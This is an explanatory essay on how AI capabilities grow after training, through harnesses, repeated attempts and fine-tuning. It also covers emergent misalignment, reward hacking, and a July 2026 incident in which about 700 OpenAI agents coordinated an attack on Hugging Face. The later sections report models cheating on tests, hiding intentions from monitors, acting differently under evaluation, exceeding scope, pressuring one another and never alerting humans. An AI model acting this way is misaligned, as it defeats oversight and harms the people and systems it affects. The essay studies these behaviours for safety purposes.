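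Tools make up for particular weaknesses. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about math, facts and dates, but access to a translation system hardly improved its translations.

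The memory a harness provides matters most on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the earliest text eventually no longer fits. The harness can save notes or a summary and put them back into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again.

Further training does change the parameters, but it usually takes little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. In one of their examples, language models wrote programming puzzles and tried to solve them, a computer checked the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the models on the correct ones. This took about 0.04% of the original compute and improved the smallest model more than switching to a model 22 times as large would have.

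### Expressing a gain as training compute

Five extra points on one benchmark can mean much more than five on another, so it is hard to say which of these methods helps most. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A technique's gain is how many times as much training compute a model of the same family would need to reach the same score without it.

For example, on a set of math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The larger version took about nine times as much compute to train, since Google trained both on 780 billion tokens and training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text.

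That figure is probably too high. Google had trained the larger PaLM on too little text for its size, so a better-planned model with the same compute would have scored higher and been harder to match. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in newer models.

Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. These numbers are out of date, since they describe models several generations old, and they come from other researchers' experiments, which weren't designed to measure this gain. The measure is also unreliable when extra training hardly helps with a task, because almost any improvement then looks enormous, and one of their estimates came out at 1.2 million. For agents, the gain often can't be calculated, because a model without a harness can't browse the web or run a program, however much compute went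 into its training.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Trying again is the simplest way to use more compute on a finished model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a task 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

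Generating many answers is useful only if the user can recognise a correct one. A user who has 50 answers and picks one at random has the same 5% chance of being right as with a single attempt. Software can check some kinds of answers, for example by running a program against a set of tests. Otherwise the user can submit the most common answer, which works if the wrong answers differ from one another but fails if the model tends to make the same mistake. Another option is to train a second model to rate the answers. In 2021 researchers did this with 100 attempts at each math word problem, and a model with about 6 billion parameters outscored one with 175 billion that was used without a second model to rate its answers.

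In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real software projects. An open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The gain is large, but far smaller than the formula predicts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 15.9% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved 82% of the problems and 250 would have solved practically all.

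The formula fails here because 15.9% is an average over easy and hard problems. Suppose a model always solves five tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95. Its average is 5%, and after 50 attempts at each task it will still have solved only five. Attempts use different random numbers but the same parameters, so a model that lacks an idea a task requires will probably lack it on every attempt. A run of failures is therefore evidence that the task is hard, and the next attempt is less likely to succeed than average.

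### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a model that needs ten times as many actions as a person on a level scores 1% for it.

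In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed the conversation when it grew long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons:

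| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the two harnesses are still 36 points apart at the maximum setting. Longer reasoning mattered a great deal in the Standard harness and very little in the other. Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

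OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts the use of general settings that are available to any customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark.

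Results from earlier in 2026 support his distinction. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a harness they had built by hand for one of the games, and it scored 97.1%. It scored zero on a game the harness wasn't built for. Much of the ability in the first result evidently came from the people who wrote the harness. The settings in the Provider Adapter contain nothing about the games, so Astra's 99.9% is much better evidence of the model's own ability.

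These differences make it easy to compare models wrongly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. Anyone who read the gap as progress between the two models would have credited the newer one with the effect of a better memory.

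### What a larger budget bought

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many are still unsolved. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 of these problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that he considered both difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. This makes success easy to recognise, though a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean.

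Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch also ran Astra with larger budgets and different harnesses. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems and used more than $220,000 of compute, compared with roughly $20,000 for one attempt at every problem under the $300 limit.

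Even the score of two depended on where Epoch set the cost limit. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the harness calculated Astra's costs using another model's lower prices, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to at least $545. In the same run, Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1931, but Epoch left this out of the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

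The repeated attempts also show how far success depends on the problem. Astra solved one problem in six out of six attempts, another in four out of four, a third in two out of four, and two more in one out of three each. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, and all of them failed. About 7% of all attempts succeeded. If every problem had been equally hard, the 172 attempts would have produced about 12 solutions. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to the first problem used only three different arguments.

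By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model, so the rise from five to 17 doesn't measure how much more Astra could solve with a larger budget. OpenAI may not have pushed the internal model very hard either. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator thezvi, the company tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of compute per solution.

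### Abilities found after release

People sometimes discover that a model already in public use can do something nobody had asked it to do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open math problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that his company's public model Claude Fable reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Alpöge works for a competitor of OpenAI, and eWeek notes that the claim needs a like-for-like comparison. Reproducing the results was also easier because OpenAI had already shown which problems an AI could solve, so no attempts were wasted on others. But if the claim is right, the ability was available to any customer before anyone knew about it.

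A better harness can have the same effect. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents and did not train the model, says its own harness raised the score to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the result would mean less if the developers had been able to study the games beforehand.

A test before release therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers. Other people can later improve the model's performance with methods that the testers didn't try or that hadn't been invented yet. Regulators who watch only for large training runs would miss most of these improvements, because the methods take so little compute.

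Repeated attempts matter most when a user can easily check the results. Someone who wants to break into a computer system can practise on a copy and will know immediately when an attack works, so a model that succeeds one time in 20 may be good enough. A model with the same success rate would be much less useful to someone planning a biological attack, who would have no safe or easy way to find out which of 20 plans works.

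A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has some control over how people use it. The developer can monitor customers' activity, limit the number of attempts, block a dangerous harness or withdraw the model. If it publishes the parameters, anyone can download them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Users can then make as many attempts as they can pay for, fine-tune the model on whatever they like, and apply any technique that appears later.

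### How large a safety margin must be

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by adding safeguards at a lower level of ability than the one they are worried about. If the buffer is large enough, testers don't have to find the highest level a model can reach. The researchers cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

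A test with a 10% pass mark can miss abilities that a user would find through repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail every task, but a user with 50 attempts at one of them would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance falls below 10% only if the success rate per attempt is under about 0.2%. A tester would need to see roughly 1,400 failures in a row to be 95% confident of a rate that low. At $300 per attempt, the limit in the Erdős benchmark, this would cost more than $400,000 for a single task.

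The gain from repeated attempts can be calculated with a formula, but nobody can calculate in the same way how much a future harness or fine-tuning method will add. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains from several techniques overlap, so that two techniques each equal to a tenfold increase in compute would together give less than a hundredfold increase. They had too little data to test this, and they left open whether the total gain has a ceiling. Past results are a poor guide to how large a margin to allow for future gains, since the techniques in their survey ranged from no gain on some tasks to very large gains on others. A developer that had measured Astra only in the Standard harness and allowed a margin of 20 points would have expected at most 83% on ARC-AGI-3.

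A developer that keeps control of its model can use a smaller margin, because it can repeat its tests whenever a better harness appears and tighten its safeguards if the scores rise. Once it publishes the parameters, the margin has to cover every technique that anyone discovers for as long as people keep copies.

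## Abilities and behaviour that training did not aim for

Models pick up abilities and habits that nobody set out to teach them. This differs from using a new harness or a larger budget to bring out more of an ability that somebody was already looking for. The unplanned abilities and habits come from generalisation, which means applying what was learned from training examples to new cases. Developers rely on generalisation, since a model that could only repeat its examples would be of little use, but they have limited control over which lessons a model applies to new cases.

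### Different ways to earn the same score

Training rewards a network only for its answers to the training examples, so two networks can earn the same score and still answer new questions very differently. This happened with the models that learned different grammar rules from the same sentences.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes neural networks that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest scans. They learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Suppose half the training scans come from a hospital where 90% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 10% do. A network could be right 90% of the time by recognising the hospital and ignoring the lungs. At a third hospital, its answers would not help a doctor work out which patients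 have pneumonia.

A skill that helps a network score well in training can also be useful for many other tasks. A network that has learned to work out what a program does at each step can use that skill to write or repair code, and also to break into a computer.

### Mythos Preview's skill at hacking

Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

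Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding software flaws but rarely managed to write an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw to attack. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with its new model, Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

It is hard to teach a model to repair software without also teaching it to attack software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The system's networking code checked that the end of a range of numbers was within limits, but didn't check the start. An attacker could crash the machine by choosing the right start. To repair the flaw, a programmer has to make the code reject the values an attacker would send.

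Anthropic said it didn't explicitly train the model for hacking, but it's unclear how much the model learned about computer security from its general training. Developers have some control over such a skill once they know about it. Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, is weaker at cyberattacks partly because the company avoided relevant training, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack's 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network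 had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Three successes are too few to show much on their own. If the two models were equally capable and had three successes in 20 attempts between them, all three would come from Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps and the Firefox results make it much more likely that the difference was real.

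### Was the skill or only its date a surprise?

People who followed the field had good reason to expect a model like this at some point. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, notes that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was already a notable jump. On isolated tasks at AISI's "apprentice" level, Mythos Preview was about as good as other leading models, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*

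The date was much harder to predict. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of hacking task the model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take an expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

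AISI puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or roughly 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend, but these are unlikely to fully explain why this result came so much sooner than either rate implies.

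The ability to write exploits was more surprising than hacking ability in general, because Opus 4.6's success rate was almost zero, which left forecasters very little to extrapolate from. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the improvement a "step-change over previous frontier models".

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Training a model on one task can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. Afterwards, when people asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.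 A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, often harmfully.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. In one, the model was trained on secure code written in response to the same requests. In the other, it was trained on the same insecure code, but users had given a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second control didn't teach the model bad intentions because a helpful assistant would have given the same answers.

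The size of the effect depends on the questions. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports both figures.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect to training on insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each.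 The model therefore had no examples of bad answers to copy, which suggests that training was strengthening something it had already learned.

To find out what this was, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became much more active also responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". When they increased its activity in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Reducing its activity in the misaligned models made them behave better.

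Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to slip a flaw into someone's code, so making the model more villainous improves its score on the insecure examples. It also makes the model more likely to act like a villain in other ways. The experiments support this account, although no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

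In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. The evidence that such stories contribute to the problem would be stronger if a model trained without them didn't develop it.

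### Cheating on the score

Reward hacking results more directly from rewarding a system for its score. In an early example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonus items, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

Recent models cheat in more sophisticated ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of the MirrorCode test, according to Rogero. It tried various ways to steal the grading criteria. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

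Cheating makes it difficult to tell what a model can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR estimated the length of software task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

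Rogero describes mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. But in an earlier METR test, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%.

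A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in other ways. Rogero reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, models that had learned to reward hack were much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

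### Habits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, so an unplanned habit can spread from one model to the next. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins surprisingly often. OpenAI concluded that it had accidentally caused this while trying to give the model a "nerdy" personality. The scoring system it used in training favoured answers that mentioned these creatures, so the model gave more such answers, and OpenAI then used some of them to train later models.

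Anyone reading that training data could have spotted the goblins. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can also spread through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with, say, cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

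Misalignment can spread in the same way, so a developer can't reliably prevent it by removing harmful text from the data. Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student were built on different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry information that only a closely related network picks up.

It isn't clear how general the effect is. The 2026 paper describes it as an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters. But the paper studies open models, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. The LoRA explanation may not apply to GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably.

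### How easily developers can prevent or reverse the changes

Some of these effects are less common than the first experiments suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, using two random seeds for each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model behave a little worse. Only two of the 12 became more misaligned with both seeds.

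Stopping training earlier usually prevented the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of the models saved during fine-tuning and found that most had nearly mastered the task before they became misaligned. In the seven affected runs, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. One run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached this point after 8 of 40 steps.

These results are less reassuring for developers of the largest models. Both models that were consistently affected had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be affected more. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that insecure code made models less aligned in all four large model families it tested. And a developer can stop at the right point only if it is already testing for the kind of misbehaviour that appears.

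Developers can also reverse much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after it had become misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a figure that reflects one ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

A model that seems to have recovered may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

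Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when asked to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. This rate is still low, so the extra training clearly helped. One of the original controls, training models to write insecure code for legitimate purposes, had seemed more harmless than it was. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose.

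Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, can backfire. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to a dataset that had led GPT-4.1 to say its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the instruction was absent from later prompts, but they almost always did when it was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had the same effect.

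### What a developer would have to monitor

To notice unplanned abilities, developers have to test each new model for every dangerous ability they are worried about, and repeat the tests when the model changes. For example, a later copy of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier copy had failed to complete.

Developers need to test for unplanned changes in behaviour on subjects far from the training task, and with prompts that resemble each kind of training data. The amount of grading grows quickly. If a developer fine-tunes a model on data from 50 sources, adapts Wang and colleagues' 44 questions to each one and collects 100 answers to every question, it has to grade 220,000 answers for each saved copy of the model. It also needs to know which model wrote any artificial training data, because reading the data won't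 reveal a trait that a model passes on through numbers.

Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though tests still found no misaligned answers. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning had been short and narrow. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

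Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where some models openly discuss how to cheat. But if developers penalise talk of cheating in this reasoning during training, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training and with monitoring the use of its models inside the company, which revealed several incidents.

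Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR says it could be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. To rule this out, evaluators would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't give them.

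## Groups of interacting agents

Most of the tests described so far examine one model or agent at a time. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. In a group, much of an agent's input comes from other agents that are responding to it, and a test of one agent leaves out these interactions.

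### Loops, shared mistakes and tipping points

In a feedback loop, the effects of an action come back as a cause of the next one. Suppose one shop's pricing agent always charges 10% more than a rival shop, and the rival's agent always charges 1% less than the first. Each round multiplies the prices by 1.1 × 0.99 = 1.089, so a book that starts at £10 costs about £129 after 30 rounds. Either agent would look sensible in a test where the other shop's price stayed fixed. (Trading programs that reacted to one another played a part in the 2010 flash crash in US share prices.)

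Correlated failure means several agents go wrong in the same way at the same time, usually because they have something in common. Suppose a company has five agents check each payment, and each agent misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss one fraud in 100,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could miss one in ten.

A tipping point is a level at which a small further change moves the whole group into a different state. Hammond and colleagues warn that minor changes to agents or the connections between them can dramatically change what a group does.

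Ten agents can all see what the others are doing. Each has a threshold, which is the share of the group that must already have broken a rule before it will do the same. These two groups differ only in agent B:

```
agent      A    B    C    D    E    F    G    H    I    J
group 1    0%  20%  20%  30%  40%  50%  60%  70%  80%  90%
group 2    0%  10%  20%  30%  40%  50%  60%  70%  80%  90%
```

Agent A has a threshold of zero, so it breaks the rule unprompted. One agent in ten has now acted. In group 1, that isn't enough for B or C, so the spread stops. In group 2, it is enough for B. Two agents have then acted, which is enough for C, and so on until all ten have joined in. The average threshold is 46% in group 1 and 45% in group 2.

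Testing each agent alone would give identical results for both groups, because only A misbehaves when there is nobody to copy. A tester who tried to measure the thresholds would need to get B's right to within a few percentage points. Real agents don't have fixed thresholds, and they respond to what the others are doing as well as to how many are doing it.

Copies of one model would probably have similar thresholds, so the outcome would depend on how many of them act unprompted. Suppose 100 copies each have a 1% chance of breaking the rule unprompted, and the rest follow once three have done so. The chance that the whole group joins in is about 8%. If each copy's chance is 2%, the chance for the group rises to about 32%. A tester who underestimated each copy's chance by one percentage point could therefore underestimate the group's by a factor of four.

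### Pooled discoveries

A group can also do things that none of its members could do alone. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and a single agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each. Working alone, it will make all three about once in a billion attempts. If 1,200 agents share whatever they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about one in three.

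This calculation overstates the benefit if the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to miss the same things. But for ten agents it gives about one chance in a million, which suggests that testing a small group isn't enough either.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally block hacking and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

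Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents made contact on an unauthorised message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to an OpenAI technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

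The agents divided up the work. In the days before the attack, one agent acted as the main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents led the attack itself and assigned their peers to separate "lanes". Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuading them to run experiments that would help the group but might make them fail their own tasks. One agent still had a very large budget when others pressed it to run such an experiment. It raised the concern that it would be giving up its own chance of success, then concluded that the sacrifice was "rational".

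The agents also adopted rules for shared work, such as calling a hold or a veto on another's plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and another complained that a peer had ignored its requests to pause. Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

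### Why they did it

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

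Knowing a capable system's goal is therefore not always enough to predict what it will do. An overseer who knew that the agents wanted a high score, and exactly how OpenAI awarded it, would have expected them to submit the flag and finish. To predict the attack, the overseer would also have needed to know about a false belief that the agents had formed by reading a research paper and then passed on to each other.

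The two accounts differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident, while the outside investigators put more weight on the agents' interest in information about the scorer. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as interested in helping peers. Agents could get more than one label, and the investigators had little time to check the labels, so these counts don't establish which motive mattered more.

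### Seven hundred decisions or one

On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. This looks like a tipping point, and some of the agents' written reasoning supports that interpretation. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," just after noting that the attack was outside the intended scope.

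OpenAI describes another agent that recognised it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The first agent might have passed a test in which no other agent urged it on.

The sudden rise could also have a simpler explanation. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same internal research model, so they probably reacted to the news from Hugging Face in similar ways. They could all have changed course at once without imitating each other. This correlated reaction would produce much the same graph as a tipping point. The quotations suggest that imitation played some part, but one event isn't enough to tell how much.

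The agents' silence was also correlated. Wijk and colleagues searched all their records and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human to what the others were doing. None of them did. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 170,000. A few agents did refuse to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But most agents that had doubts carried on, and some that considered reporting the attack saw no obvious way to do it.

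### What the investigators could check

The outside investigation is valuable because OpenAI didn't pay for it and the investigators saw the agents' unedited reasoning, but it was short and narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI responded. They had no access to the main model, so they couldn't run a second group of agents to see whether it would do the same thing.

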